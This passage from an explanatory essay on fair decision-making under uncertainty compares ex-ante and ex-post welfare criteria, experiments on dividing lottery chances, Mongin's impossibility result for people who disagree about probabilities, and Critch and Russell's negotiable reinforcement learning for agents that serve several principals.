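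In some rounds, participants then learned whether the winning ticket was one of theirs, but not which one. If it was, they were allowed to reallocate their ten tickets, which they had not been told in advance. An even split gave the families equal chances from that point on. Judged from the start, though, always splitting evenly at this stage would give A a 65% chance, with 40% from the computer's tickets and 25% from the participant's.

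Participants who had previously made only advance decisions revised 68.3% of their allocations. Across the four main groups, the most common pattern, in 44.3% of cases, was to equalize overall chances first and then switch to an even split. Participants equalized overall chances and then left the allocation alone, as Machina's mother would, in only 17.2% of cases. Most participants had a preference, rather than the indifference ESR would suggest. In a separate group, participants declined to give all the tickets to the less favoured family in 75% of decisions when doing so would add 10 cents in prize money, and in 47% when it would add \$5.

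Two further tests suggest that the reversals are not recalculated SER, even though they look like it. In the first, 46 participants gave advance instructions for what to do if one of their tickets won. Someone who wanted equal overall chances should have repeated the original allocation, which already covered that case. Of the instructions, 57% were for an even split, and only 16% preserved equal overall chances.

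In the second test, 72 participants could give up the opportunity to revise. They preferred to give it up 40.6% of the time and to keep it 30.2% of the time. But those who had earlier switched twice from equal overall chances to an even split preferred to keep it more than 50% of the time and to give it up only 17% of the time. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of the others just wanted to avoid entering the same answer twice.

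Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude was a steady preference for a simple rule of treating the families equally in each decision. In a survey afterwards, no participant remarked on a conflict between the two allocations, and several explained their revision by saying they had used the same logic as before. The researchers leave open whether people would still endorse the rule if they fully understood its effect on overall chances.

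The participants had nothing at stake and revised before anyone knew which family had won, so the experiment doesn't show that people would agree to Ben's second toss after Abby had won the first. But it suggests that a designer who fits a welfare function to people's judgements about fair chances will get different answers before and after some of the uncertainty is resolved.

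## Objectives that count both chances and outcomes

It is natural to prefer Diamond's coin toss to giving A the benefit outright, and to prefer an even split to the coin toss. SER produces only the first preference because it ranks the coin toss equal to the even split, while ESR produces only the second because it ranks the coin toss equal to giving A the benefit outright. An objective that produces both preferences has to count people's chances as well as their outcomes.

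### Averaging the two scores

The simplest such objective is a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on people's prospects:

$$W(\pi) = \lambda\,u\big(E[G]\big) + (1-\lambda)\,E\big[u(G)\big]$$

With the sum of square roots as the welfare function and $\lambda = 1/2$, Diamond's case comes out as follows.

| Policy | SER | ESR | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
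| A for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1.41 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Half each for certain | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same order, as does any other symmetric and strictly concave $u$. The weight matters when sharing wastes some of the benefit. With a weight of one half, the planner prefers sharing to the coin flip if each person gets more than 0.36 of the benefit, compared with 0.25 under ESR and 0.5 under SER.

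In Mongin and Pivato's account, Fleurbaey objects that averages of this kind can have the faults of both criteria. The square-root example bears this out. Suppose that the coin toss wastes a tenth of the benefit. Both of its outcomes are now worse than the sure gift by the planner's own standard, yet it scores 1.15 against 1. The planner would accept a loss of up to 31% to hold the toss. The same planner also overrides people's shared expectations. The narrow gamble from the earlier comparison scores 13.17 and the wide one 12.71, although both people expect more from the wide one. To agree with them, the planner would have to put a weight of more than 93% on prospects. (A planner who recalculates after the draw will also keep tossing the coin, as under SER.)

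The average does satisfy a weaker version of the Pareto principle. The economists Gajdos and Maurin, who proposed a more general compromise, require the planner to follow people's preferences only when they are unanimous both before and after the draw. In that case, both terms of the average favour the same policy if $u$ is increasing.

### Axioms for a weighted average

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives a weighted average from axioms. The model describes a person with a stake in the result. One of two brothers finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly, and feel guilty, or toss a coin with his brother, and feel envious if he loses. If $x_1$ is his own payoff and $x_2$ his brother's, his utility without risk is

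$$U(x) = x_1 - \alpha\max(x_2-x_1,0) - \beta\max(x_1-x_2,0)$$

where $\alpha$ measures envy and $\beta$ guilt. He values a lottery $p$ at

$$V(p) = \delta\,U\big(E_p[x]\big) + (1-\delta)\,E_p\big[U(x)\big]$$

so $\delta$ is the weight he gives to equal chances. Saito proves that a person's preferences have this form, extended to any number of other people, if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

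- The person can rank all lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps, and prefers more to less when everyone gets the same.
- The person doesn't like someone else to get more, or less, than everybody else.
- Blending the payoffs of two allocations with those of a third doesn't change their order, provided that the blending never combines a case where someone is ahead of the person with one where they are behind.
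- Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of an *equal* allocation doesn't change their order.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another both in its expected allocation and in the average quality of its outcomes, it is at least as good overall.

The fourth condition weakens the independence axiom by requiring it only for mixtures with allocations in which everyone gets the same. Adding a chance of an allocation can change who has the better prospects only if that allocation is unequal. The fifth condition is mainly what limits the person's concerns to chances and outcomes.

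Saito also shows how to measure $\delta$. An experimenter first finds a person's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from choices without risk. The experimenter then offers a lottery in which the person gets 0 and the other person has an even chance of gaining or losing 1, and finds the amount $c$ such that the person considers both people receiving $c$ for certain just as good as the lottery. The weight is $\delta = 1 + 2c/(\alpha+\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $c = -0.3$, then $\delta = 0.6$.

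A person who prefers some random mixtures of options to any of the options alone may randomize on purpose. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021), a follow-up to the model, examines this behaviour and finds violations of first-order stochastic dominance, preference reversals, and cases where adding an option makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

### The lowest of several weighted averages

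Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different compromise in 1997. A *weighting* assigns a weight to each person in each state of the world, and the weights add up to 1. The planner calculates a policy's weighted average payoff under every weighting in a chosen set and takes the lowest. Mongin and Pivato explain this with Diamond's case, using four weightings.

| Weighting | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails |
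|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The sure gift to A scores 0.7 under the first two weightings and 0.3 under the others, so its value is 0.3. Diamond's coin, which gives the gift to A on heads and to B on tails, has a value of 0.4. An even split scores 0.5 under every weighting, so its value is 0.5. The same is true of a *shared coin* that gives both people 1 on heads and nothing on tails.

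This rule also violates independence, because the sure gifts to A and to B are each worth 0.3 but a coin toss between them is worth 0.4. It still satisfies a limited form of the axiom, as Saito's model does. Mixing two policies in the same proportion with the same guaranteed, equal amount for A and B scales both values by the same factor and adds the same constant, so their order doesn't change.

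The half-and-half score from the first table rates the shared coin and Diamond's coin equally, because the expected sum of square roots depends only on each person's own gamble. Both coins give each person the same prospects, but the shared coin never leaves them unequal, so anyone who cares about equal outcomes should prefer it. Using Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent as the welfare function instead of the sum solves this problem.

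| Policy | Lowest weighted average | Half and half, sum of square roots | Half and half, equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Diamond's coin | 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.375 |
| Shared coin | 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.5 |
| Half each for certain | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the same order as the first but requires choosing only one weight. By contrast, Mongin and Pivato find it unclear how a planner should pick a set of weightings, or what the weights mean. Without uncertainty, different sets can yield the average income, the lowest income or the Gini rule, which for two people is three quarters of the lower income plus a quarter of the higher.

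### One function inside the average and one outside

Kim and colleagues combine the criteria by nesting them. They apply a function $F$ to the return of each run, average the results, and apply a second function to the averages. They call the second function $G$, but since $G$ already stands for the return here, it will be $\Phi$:

$$J(\pi) = \Phi\big(E[F(G)]\big)$$

$F$ can produce several numbers for each run, and $\Phi$ combines their averages. The objective is SER if $F$ leaves the return unchanged and $\Phi = u$, and ESR if $F = u$ and $\Phi$ leaves the average unchanged. The weighted average of SER and ESR is also a special case, where $F(x) = (x, u(x))$ gives the return vector and its utility, and $\Phi(v,w) = \lambda u(v) + (1-\lambda)w$.

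To compute a policy, the designer combines the methods for the two criteria. With the accumulated return in the agent's state, the telescoping construction turns each component of $F$ into a sum of per-step rewards. This leaves an SER problem on the enlarged state, and the problem is convex whenever $\Phi$ is concave, even if $F$ isn't. The best policy may need both memory and randomization.

AETDICE, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues built for this objective, learns from a fixed dataset. Its theory requires the data to cover every reachable combination of state, time and accumulated return, and this coverage becomes harder to achieve with each extra objective. Starting some recorded runs with a non-zero accumulated return helps only partly.

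For fairness problems they propose a family called the *balanced scalarized return* (BSR), with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It uses the function

$$u_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}, \qquad u_1(x) = \log x$$

BSR applies $u_{1-\alpha}$ to each component of a run's return, averages over runs, applies $u_\alpha$ to each average, and adds up the results. When $\alpha = 0$, it takes the logarithm before averaging, which gives ESR with logarithmic Nash welfare. Taking the logarithm after averaging, as BSR does when $\alpha = 1$, gives SER, except that the formula subtracts 1 from each return.

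In the three-action problem, the balanced action is best when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, and the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is best when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the inner function turns 9, 4 and 1 into 4, 2 and 0, so the coin toss averages (2, 2), the same as the balanced action.

BSR is less of a compromise between chances and outcomes than it seems, because its inner function treats each person's return separately. Like expected logarithmic Nash welfare, it ignores whether people do well together or at each other's expense. Lowering $\alpha$ only makes the planner more cautious on each person's behalf, though this often leads to balanced runs. To count unequal outcomes directly, at least one component of $F$ has to depend on everyone's returns in a way that doesn't split into a separate term for each person.

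### The AETDICE experiments

Kim and colleagues tested BSR in the taxi problem described earlier, where the ESR policy serves both groups in every run and the SER policy serves one group per run. As they raised $\alpha$, one-sided runs gradually appeared. With $\alpha = 0.45$, a taxi that had already served the first group three times chose at random between continuing with that group and switching.

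They also trained a separate policy for each objective and scored it on all three. Each did best on its own. The BSR policy was closer to SER than to the middle, though, with an ESR score of 0.19 compared with 1.20 for the ESR policy and 0.11 for the SER policy. On the BSR measure itself, it beat the ESR policy by only −0.788 to −0.797. (Scores are comparable only within one measure. The ESR policy has a higher ESR score than SER score, which Jensen's inequality rules out if both use the same logarithmic scale.)

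The second task is a maze in which a point collects reward for staying close to two or three separate goals over 300 steps. The table gives results for three goals, averaged over three training runs. ESR-IQL is the paper's adaptation of a standard offline method to ESR.

| Policy | ESR score | BSR score ($\alpha = 0.5$) | SER score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AETDICE for ESR | 6.79 | 11.76 | 10.15 | 86 |
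| AETDICE for BSR | 4.72 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 120 |
| AETDICE for SER | −0.19 | 11.43 | 12.81 | 214 |
| ESR-IQL | 7.20 | 12.03 | 10.17 | 87 |

Balancing the goals within each run lowers total reward here because the agent spends time travelling between them, and the SER policy collects about two and a half times as much reward as the ESR policy. The BSR policy falls between the two on both scores and on total reward. But ESR-IQL, which doesn't optimize BSR, nearly matches the BSR policy's BSR score. With two goals, the three AETDICE policies had BSR scores of 11.90, 11.93 and 11.82, too close to separate reliably. Quite different policies may therefore have nearly the same BSR score, which would make $\alpha$ a weak control in such tasks.

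The baselines weren't always strong. In the three-goal maze, a learner that weighted the goals equally reached a total reward of 177, less than the SER policy, even though equal weights should maximize total reward.

Two further experiments used simulated robots and five training runs. In the first, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving in two perpendicular directions. The inner function, $\exp(x/50)$, rewards concentrating on one direction in each run. When $\Phi$ was a weighted sum, the robot specialized in the same direction every time. When $\Phi$ was a sum of logarithms, it went one way in 67% of runs and the other way in 33%. On this nested objective, AETDICE scored 13.69, the best baseline (a learner with equal linear weights) scored 13.05, and FairDICE, the earlier method for SER, scored 13.04. Since these scores are sums of logarithms, the product of the two expected utilities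 was about 1.9 times as high for AETDICE as for either of the others.

AETDICE's advantage was smaller in other tests. With data from less skilled policies, its component scores give a result of about 12.96, against 12.87 for FairDICE. For a two-legged robot trained on expert data, AETDICE scored 13.87 with a standard deviation of 0.78, while FairDICE scored 13.78. If the two directions were two people, this objective would make every run as unequal as possible and balance only the averages. Nesting makes such combinations possible, but the designer still has to decide which are fair.

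The other robot experiment rewarded distance relative to energy use. When energy had most of the weight, the two-legged robot often fell over, since a robot on the ground uses little energy. Kim and colleagues added a safety score as a second component of $F$, and the falls stopped. They describe this score as a penalty on individual runs that come close to a safety threshold. But their combined formula, as written, averages safety over runs before taking the logarithm, so very safe runs could make up for dangerous ones. To protect each run, the formula would have to take the logarithm of each run's safety before averaging.

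### What the SER form can express

In a formal sense, a designer can give weight to outcomes without going beyond SER, because SER can reproduce any ESR ranking if the designer can also choose new rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define such comparisons in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One type of objective can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only *stationary* policies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state.

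Under these definitions, the designer can create one reward component for every possible transition (a state, an action and a next state) that equals 1 whenever that transition occurs. The average return then measures how often the policy makes each transition. These frequencies determine the policy's action probabilities in every state it visits, which determine its ESR score. The ESR score is therefore a function of average returns, and the designer can use that function as $u$ under SER. ESR can't reproduce every SER objective, because no ESR objective can rank Diamond's coin above both sure gifts.

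This doesn't help someone decide which criterion is fair, because the components no longer represent people. An environment with 10 states and 3 actions has 300 components. If the components have to be two people's welfare levels, SER must score a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) the same as a certain (5, 5), while ESR with Nash welfare scores them differently. The function may also change with the environment, and it isn't guaranteed to be concave, so the convex methods for SER may not apply. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 types they compare are impractical to optimize in general.

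The restriction to stationary policies also excludes the history-dependent policies that ESR usually needs. Suppose an agent chooses twice in the same state between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and picks the first action by coin toss. It can then repeat that action, for a total of (2, 0) or (0, 2), or switch, for a total of (1, 1). Repeating and switching produce the same transition frequencies, so any function of those frequencies scores them equally, whereas ESR with Nash welfare scores switching higher.

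### Randomizing only among acceptable outcomes

A planner can set a minimum standard for outcomes and use a lottery only among those that meet it, instead of trading chances off against outcomes. One possible standard from research on fair division is *Fair Share*, used in *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019). If $n$ people divide an object that will be chosen at random, each must get at least $1/n$ of the utility they would expect from having the whole object.

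In their example, a company has two repairers and gets jobs from three towns. The repairers want as little work as possible, so Fair Share limits each one's expected burden to half the burden of doing every job.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Burden for repairer 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Burden for repairer 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Sending whichever repairer minds the job less gives the first an expected burden of 0.25 and the second 2.75, for a total of 3. Tossing a coin for each job would give each repairer 2, so the second bears more than a fair share. The best fair rule sends the first repairer to three eighths of the jobs in town C, which lowers the second's burden to 2 and raises the total by about 6%, to 3.19.

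This guarantee concerns expectations only. Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider it especially compelling for repeated decisions, and a repairer could still get every unpleasant job in a given week. But a simple procedure can protect people both before and after the draw. Suppose that $n$ people divide several indivisible items, and that each values a bundle at the sum of its items. The planner draws a random order, and people take turns in that order, round after round, each picking their favourite remaining item. Then:

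- before the draw, everyone expects at least $1/n$ of the value that they place on all the items together;
- after the draw, nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own once a single item is removed from it.

The first guarantee holds because earlier picks have removed at most $t-1$ items by pick number $t$, so whoever picks then gets something at least as good as their own $t$-th favourite. Each person has a $1/n$ chance of making that pick, and adding up over all picks gives the result. For the second guarantee, we compare our person's bundle with another person's, leaving out the first item the other person took. Each of the other person's later items was still available when our person made the pick before it, and our person chose something they liked at least as much.

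These guarantees assume that people pick according to their true preferences, and the second is weak when there are few items. With a single item, the procedure is a random draw, and the second guarantee holds only because the loser would have no complaint if the winner's item were removed.

A learning agent can do the same by maximizing SER subject to a floor on each run's outcome. In the three-action problem, a floor of 2 for each person leaves only the balanced action, while a floor of 1 also allows the coin toss. On the enlarged state, the designer can require that the policy never end a run with a total below the floor. If bad luck makes this impossible, the designer can cap the probability of such runs. Both conditions are linear in the visit frequencies, so the problem stays convex when $u$ is concave.

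In Diamond's case, no policy can meet a positive floor, because someone always goes without. The planner could instead keep only the policies with the highest ESR score and use SER to choose among them. This rule ranks the coin above the gift, and an even split above both. But if A would gain 1.01 from the benefit and B would gain 1, the gift to A has a slightly higher ESR score, so the rule selects it and B has no chance of the benefit. To avoid this, the planner has to accept policies with ESR scores slightly below the highest and decide how far below they can be.

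### How people weigh chances against outcomes

Experiments might help set the weight on chances. In one by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, which Saito describes, 60 participants could take one euro, donate it to the Red Cross, or let a 50-50 lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery. Expected utility can't account for a strict preference for the lottery, so these choices suggest that some people value the chance itself. In three similar studies, a considerable number of participants gave themselves and a passive recipient equal chances of winning a prize.

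The share who choose a lottery says little about how much weight people put on chances, however. Suppose that someone divides the chances of a single prize between themselves and one other person, and feels more envy than guilt. In Saito's model, they strictly prefer an even lottery to keeping the prize only if

$$\delta > \frac{1+\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.6$, $\delta$ must exceed 0.87. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, no possible $\delta$ is high enough. A participant who keeps the euro may therefore care a lot about equal chances but feel too little guilt to give it up. In the model, people either split the chances evenly or keep the euro, except at the exact threshold, so a participant who takes a 70% chance doesn't fit it.

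Choosing the lottery is ambiguous too. The Red Cross has no obvious claim to equal treatment with the participant, and some people may have randomized because they couldn't decide between generosity and self-interest. Asking participants for the equal sure amount $c$, as Saito proposes, would measure $\delta$ more directly, but they would still be comparing their own payoff with another person's, which a hospital allocating a kidney doesn't do. Participants who divided lottery tickets between Kenyan families had nothing at stake, so their position was closer to the hospital's, but many of them changed their allocations partway through the draw. Even a stable average weight wouldn't establish which choice is fair, because it would only describe what people choose.

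## People who disagree about probabilities

In all the examples so far, everyone has used the same probabilities. That is reasonable for a coin toss, but people often disagree about how likely a drought is or whether a new medicine will work. SER then needs a further decision, because it contains a separate expectation for each person. The planner can calculate A's prospects with A's probabilities and B's with B's,

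$$u\big(E_A[G_A],\,E_B[G_B]\big)$$

or apply a single set of probabilities to both. ESR leaves only the second option. It averages the utility of everyone's returns together, and that number doesn't belong to any one person, so the planner has to settle on one set of probabilities.

Economists infer beliefs of this kind from choices, because the problem doesn't specify the probabilities as it does in roulette. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities, which is called *subjective expected utility*.

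### The impossibility result

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, and it breaks down without them. Mongin proved this in 1995, after Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, John Broome and others had found related results. For two people, Mongin and Pivato state the conditions as follows:

- A and B each maximize subjective expected utility.
- The planner does too.
- The planner respects the ex ante Pareto principle.
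- A and B rank at least one pair of options in the same way.

If A and B have different utility functions, it follows that they must have identical probabilities.

Two states of the world are enough to show why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle forces the planner's expected utility to be a weighted sum of A's and B's, with positive weights $a_A$ and $a_B$. Let $q_A(1)$ be A's probability for state 1, and so on. If the planner changes only what happens in state 1, A's utility counts in proportion to $a_A\,q_A(1)$ and B's in proportion to $a_B\,q_B(1)$. In state 2 the proportions are $a_A\,q_A(2)$ and $a_B\,q_B(2)$. But the planner has a single utility function for outcomes, so the trade-off between A and B has to be the same in both states:

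$$\frac{q_A(1)}{q_B(1)} = \frac{q_A(2)}{q_B(2)}$$

Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so both ratios must equal 1, as long as B's utility function isn't a rescaled or reversed version of A's. If A gives the states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, a planner with equal weights would have to count A's utility 1.5 times as much as B's in state 1 and two thirds as much in state 2.

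When people share the same probabilities, a linear welfare function satisfies both the Pareto principle and expected utility theory, but when they disagree, even a linear function can't satisfy both. A planner who adds up each person's expected utility, calculated with that person's own beliefs, respects the Pareto principle but doesn't maximize expected utility. If the planner instead adds up people's utilities and takes the expectation under one set of beliefs, the planner maximizes expected utility but sometimes chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

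Weakening the axioms doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if statewise dominance replaces the central axiom of Savage's theory. Another option is to let the planner's values depend on the state. For example, a planner who cares about income distribution in normal times might stop caring about it if climate change had destroyed most life on earth. But without a fixed utility function, the planner's choices no longer determine a unique set of probabilities, so we can't infer the planner's beliefs from them.

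### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most theorists therefore question the Pareto principle. Mongin called it *spurious unanimity* when people agree on a choice only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with a gamble that A and B can accept or refuse. Refusing gives both of them 0.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
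| B's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A's utility from the gamble | 20 | −10 |
| B's utility from the gamble | −10 | 20 |

A and B each expect $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$, so both want the gamble, but A wants it because state 1 seems likely and B wants it because state 2 does. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

The numbers in the table are milder than a war, because the winner gains more than the loser loses. A utilitarian planner would accept this gamble whatever the probabilities, since total utility is 10 in either state. Suppose instead that the loser loses 25. Each person still expects a gain of 2, but the total is now −5 in either state. If both start with a welfare of 30 and the welfare function is the sum of square roots, the scores are:

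| Criterion | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| SER with each person's own beliefs | 10.95 | 11.31 |
| SER with even odds for both | 10.95 | 10.49 |
| ESR with any beliefs | 10.95 | 9.31 |

SER accepts the gamble only if it uses each person's own beliefs. With any single set of probabilities, it refuses.

A common objection to using people's own beliefs is that it gives them authority over facts as well as values. The planner has no standing to correct A's preferences between outcomes, but A's probabilities can conflict with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, avoids the problem by having an impartial evaluator, who may be imperfectly informed, judge how good each person's prospects are. The Pareto principle then applies to what the evaluator judges good for people, not to what they prefer given their own beliefs. The drawback is that a policy can count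 as better for everyone when nobody affected by it agrees.

### Limiting the principle to shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the Pareto principle but apply it only to choices where people agree on the relevant probabilities. If A and B agree that a coin is fair, the planner has to respect their shared preference for a bet on it, but doesn't have to respect their preference for the gamble above, because they disagree about the probabilities of the states it depends on.

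With this restriction, the impossibility disappears. The planner's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of A's and B's, and the planner's probability for any event is a weighted average of theirs:

$$q(E) = c_A\,q_A(E) + c_B\,q_B(E), \qquad c_A + c_B = 1$$

The planner weights beliefs separately from utilities, so it can trust a hydrologist's forecast more than a farmer's without giving the hydrologist's interests more weight. With equal weights on beliefs and equal weights on utilities, the planner gives each state a probability of 0.5, accepts the gamble with a loss of 10 and refuses the one with a loss of 25.

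However, people can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. In Mongin and Pivato's counterexample, A and B want the same things and both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for states 1, 2 and 3. A then learns that state 3 is false, and B learns that state 1 is false. They choose between two options. One pays each of them 100 in states 1 and 3, and the other pays each of them 100 in state 2.

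| | A's new belief | B's new belief | Planner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| State 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| State 3 | 0% | 96% | 48% |

A and B now both give the first option a 96% chance of paying. Because they agree, the restricted principle requires the planner to choose that option. But their combined information rules out every state except state 2, where the first option pays nothing and the second is certain to pay. Averaging their beliefs gives state 2, the true state, a probability of 4%.

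The planner can avoid this mistake. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people's probabilities already reveal this private information. A's zero probability for state 3 shows what A learned, and the planner needs to know A's probabilities anyway to apply the restricted principle. So before deciding how to weigh a disagreement, the planner should find out whether people would still disagree after sharing their information.

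The repair also depends on people having precise probabilities. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* shows that the impossibility result holds again, even with the restricted principle, for a wide variety of models in which people have only a range of probabilities. Other conditions allow the planner to combine people's ranges. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), one of them requires every probability in the planner's range to be a weighted average of probabilities that individuals hold. If A thinks the chance of a drought is 20–30% and B thinks it is 50–60%, the planner's range must lie between 20% and 60%.

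Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone must prefer the option, and a single set of probabilities must exist that would justify the preference for all of them, even if nobody holds those probabilities. The gamble with a loss of 10 passes because both people would expect to gain 5 at even odds. The gamble with a loss of 25 fails because A would gain on average only if the probability of state 1 were above 5/9, and B only if it were below 4/9.

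A planner might respect only agreement about final outcomes, as ESR does with an increasing welfare function. Mongin and Pivato cite an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that outcomes in one description are gambles in a more detailed one. A taxi designer may treat a ride to the hospital as an outcome, but whether the passenger arrives in time for treatment is uncertain, and people may disagree about it. A planner who keeps refining the description can repeatedly reverse its choice between two options.

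### An agent whose weights change

Disagreement about probabilities also affects an agent that acts for several people over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot will see whether the cake is red or green before dividing it. Neither owner cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

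If the robot always halves the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ by their own beliefs, so before anyone sees the cake, both owners prefer the second policy.

To find the general rule, we start from the fact that every Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each with that owner's beliefs. (This holds because the robot can choose between policies at random, so the achievable pairs of expectations form a convex set.) We then split the sum by what the robot observes:

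$$w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B] = \sum_o \Big( w_A P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A\mid o] + w_B P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B\mid o] \Big)$$

The robot chooses separately after each observation $o$, so it should maximize each bracket on its own. Within a bracket, Alice's utility has a weight of $w_A P_A(o)$, her starting weight times the probability that she gave to what the robot saw. The ratio of the weights therefore changes with each observation:

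$$\frac{w_A'}{w_B'} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}\cdot\frac{P_A(o)}{P_B(o)}$$

With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and lowers Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the weights stayed equal, the robot would always halve the cake. Other fixed weights would not give both owners 27 either, because they would favour the same person whatever the colour.

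If the owners have the same beliefs, the ratio $P_A(o)/P_B(o)$ is always 1 and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case. If they disagree, the weights change in the way that the impossibility proof required and a planner with a fixed utility function couldn't allow. The same rule applies to SER with a concave welfare function and each person's own beliefs, with the function's slopes at the best average as the starting weights.

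Small disagreements can add up. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure of red and Bob is 60% sure of green. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.6, and the robot halves the cake because it gives everything to one person only when that person's weight is above 2/3. But suppose the robot first sees two independent signals, each with the same 60–40 disagreement. If both are red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, so her weight is about 0.69 and she gets the whole cake.

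Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves would fail 20% of the time. When every move did succeed, the agent headed for goal 2 until it had made eight successful moves, then turned towards goal 1. Each success had multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8, for a total factor of about 6. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

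Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing principal would expect at each point. The second principal's expected reward dropped sharply only when the agent turned away from goal 2, while the first principal's collapsed after the failed move. The researchers note that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

### A fair bargain or a bet nobody should be held to

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a longer version of the argument, defends the shift as a bargain. People who know each other's beliefs and still disagree can both expect more from a policy that settles the bet than from one that doesn't. A better deal might persuade two countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

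But the cake policy is also a case of spurious unanimity. Alice expects Bob to get only 3 from it, and Bob expects the same for her, so each accepts a deal that they believe is terrible for the other. For any single probability $p$ of red, Alice's expected utility is $30p$ and Bob's is $30(1-p)$. At least one of these is at most 15, compared with 20 from halving the cake, so the policy fails the no-betting test. ESR with the sum of utilities, or any symmetric concave function of them, halves the cake whatever the agent believes.

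It also seems odd to give someone's interests more weight because their predictions were better. The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, as if either Alice were right about the world and her utility were the correct one to maximize, or Bob were right about both. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction. A better defence is that Alice and Bob agreed to the terms, though its strength depends on how good the agreement was.

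An agreement carries some weight if two companies negotiated over the policy, but much less if a designer infers users' beliefs from their behaviour and calculates that they would accept the bet. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further, and they call this assumption critical. Without it, the agent may penalize someone just for not having heard what the other person knew. Critch and Russell add that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Bob has to accept getting nothing when a red cake is in front of him, much as Ben had to accept losing the toss.

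One NIPS reviewer of the paper doubted that people would agree to such a policy, since they often prefer a fair result to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. Another thought that the rule would discourage cheating, because an accurate model of the world earns more weight, but Alice can gain by lying in the cake example. If she is 90% sure of red but says 50%, her weight is 0.83 after a red cake and 0.36 after a green one. She then gets all of a red cake and half of a green one, so she expects 29 instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest.

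Bob then expects 18, less than he would get if the robot always halved the cake. He could refuse the deal or ask for a higher starting weight. The rule doesn't guarantee that people report their beliefs honestly or that each of them does better than they would without an agreement, and Critch leaves both problems open.

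## Choosing a criterion for AI that serves many people

Designers of systems for many people rarely say whether they use SER or ESR, but their formulas usually make it clear. Chouaki and colleagues find that researchers studying fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly optimize SER and largely ignore ESR.

### Where published methods take the average

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) compares three welfare functions for a learner that serves several people with different reward functions: the minimum, the product (Nash welfare), and generalized Gini welfare, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the most weight to the worst-off. All three take people's expected returns as inputs, so they are forms of SER.

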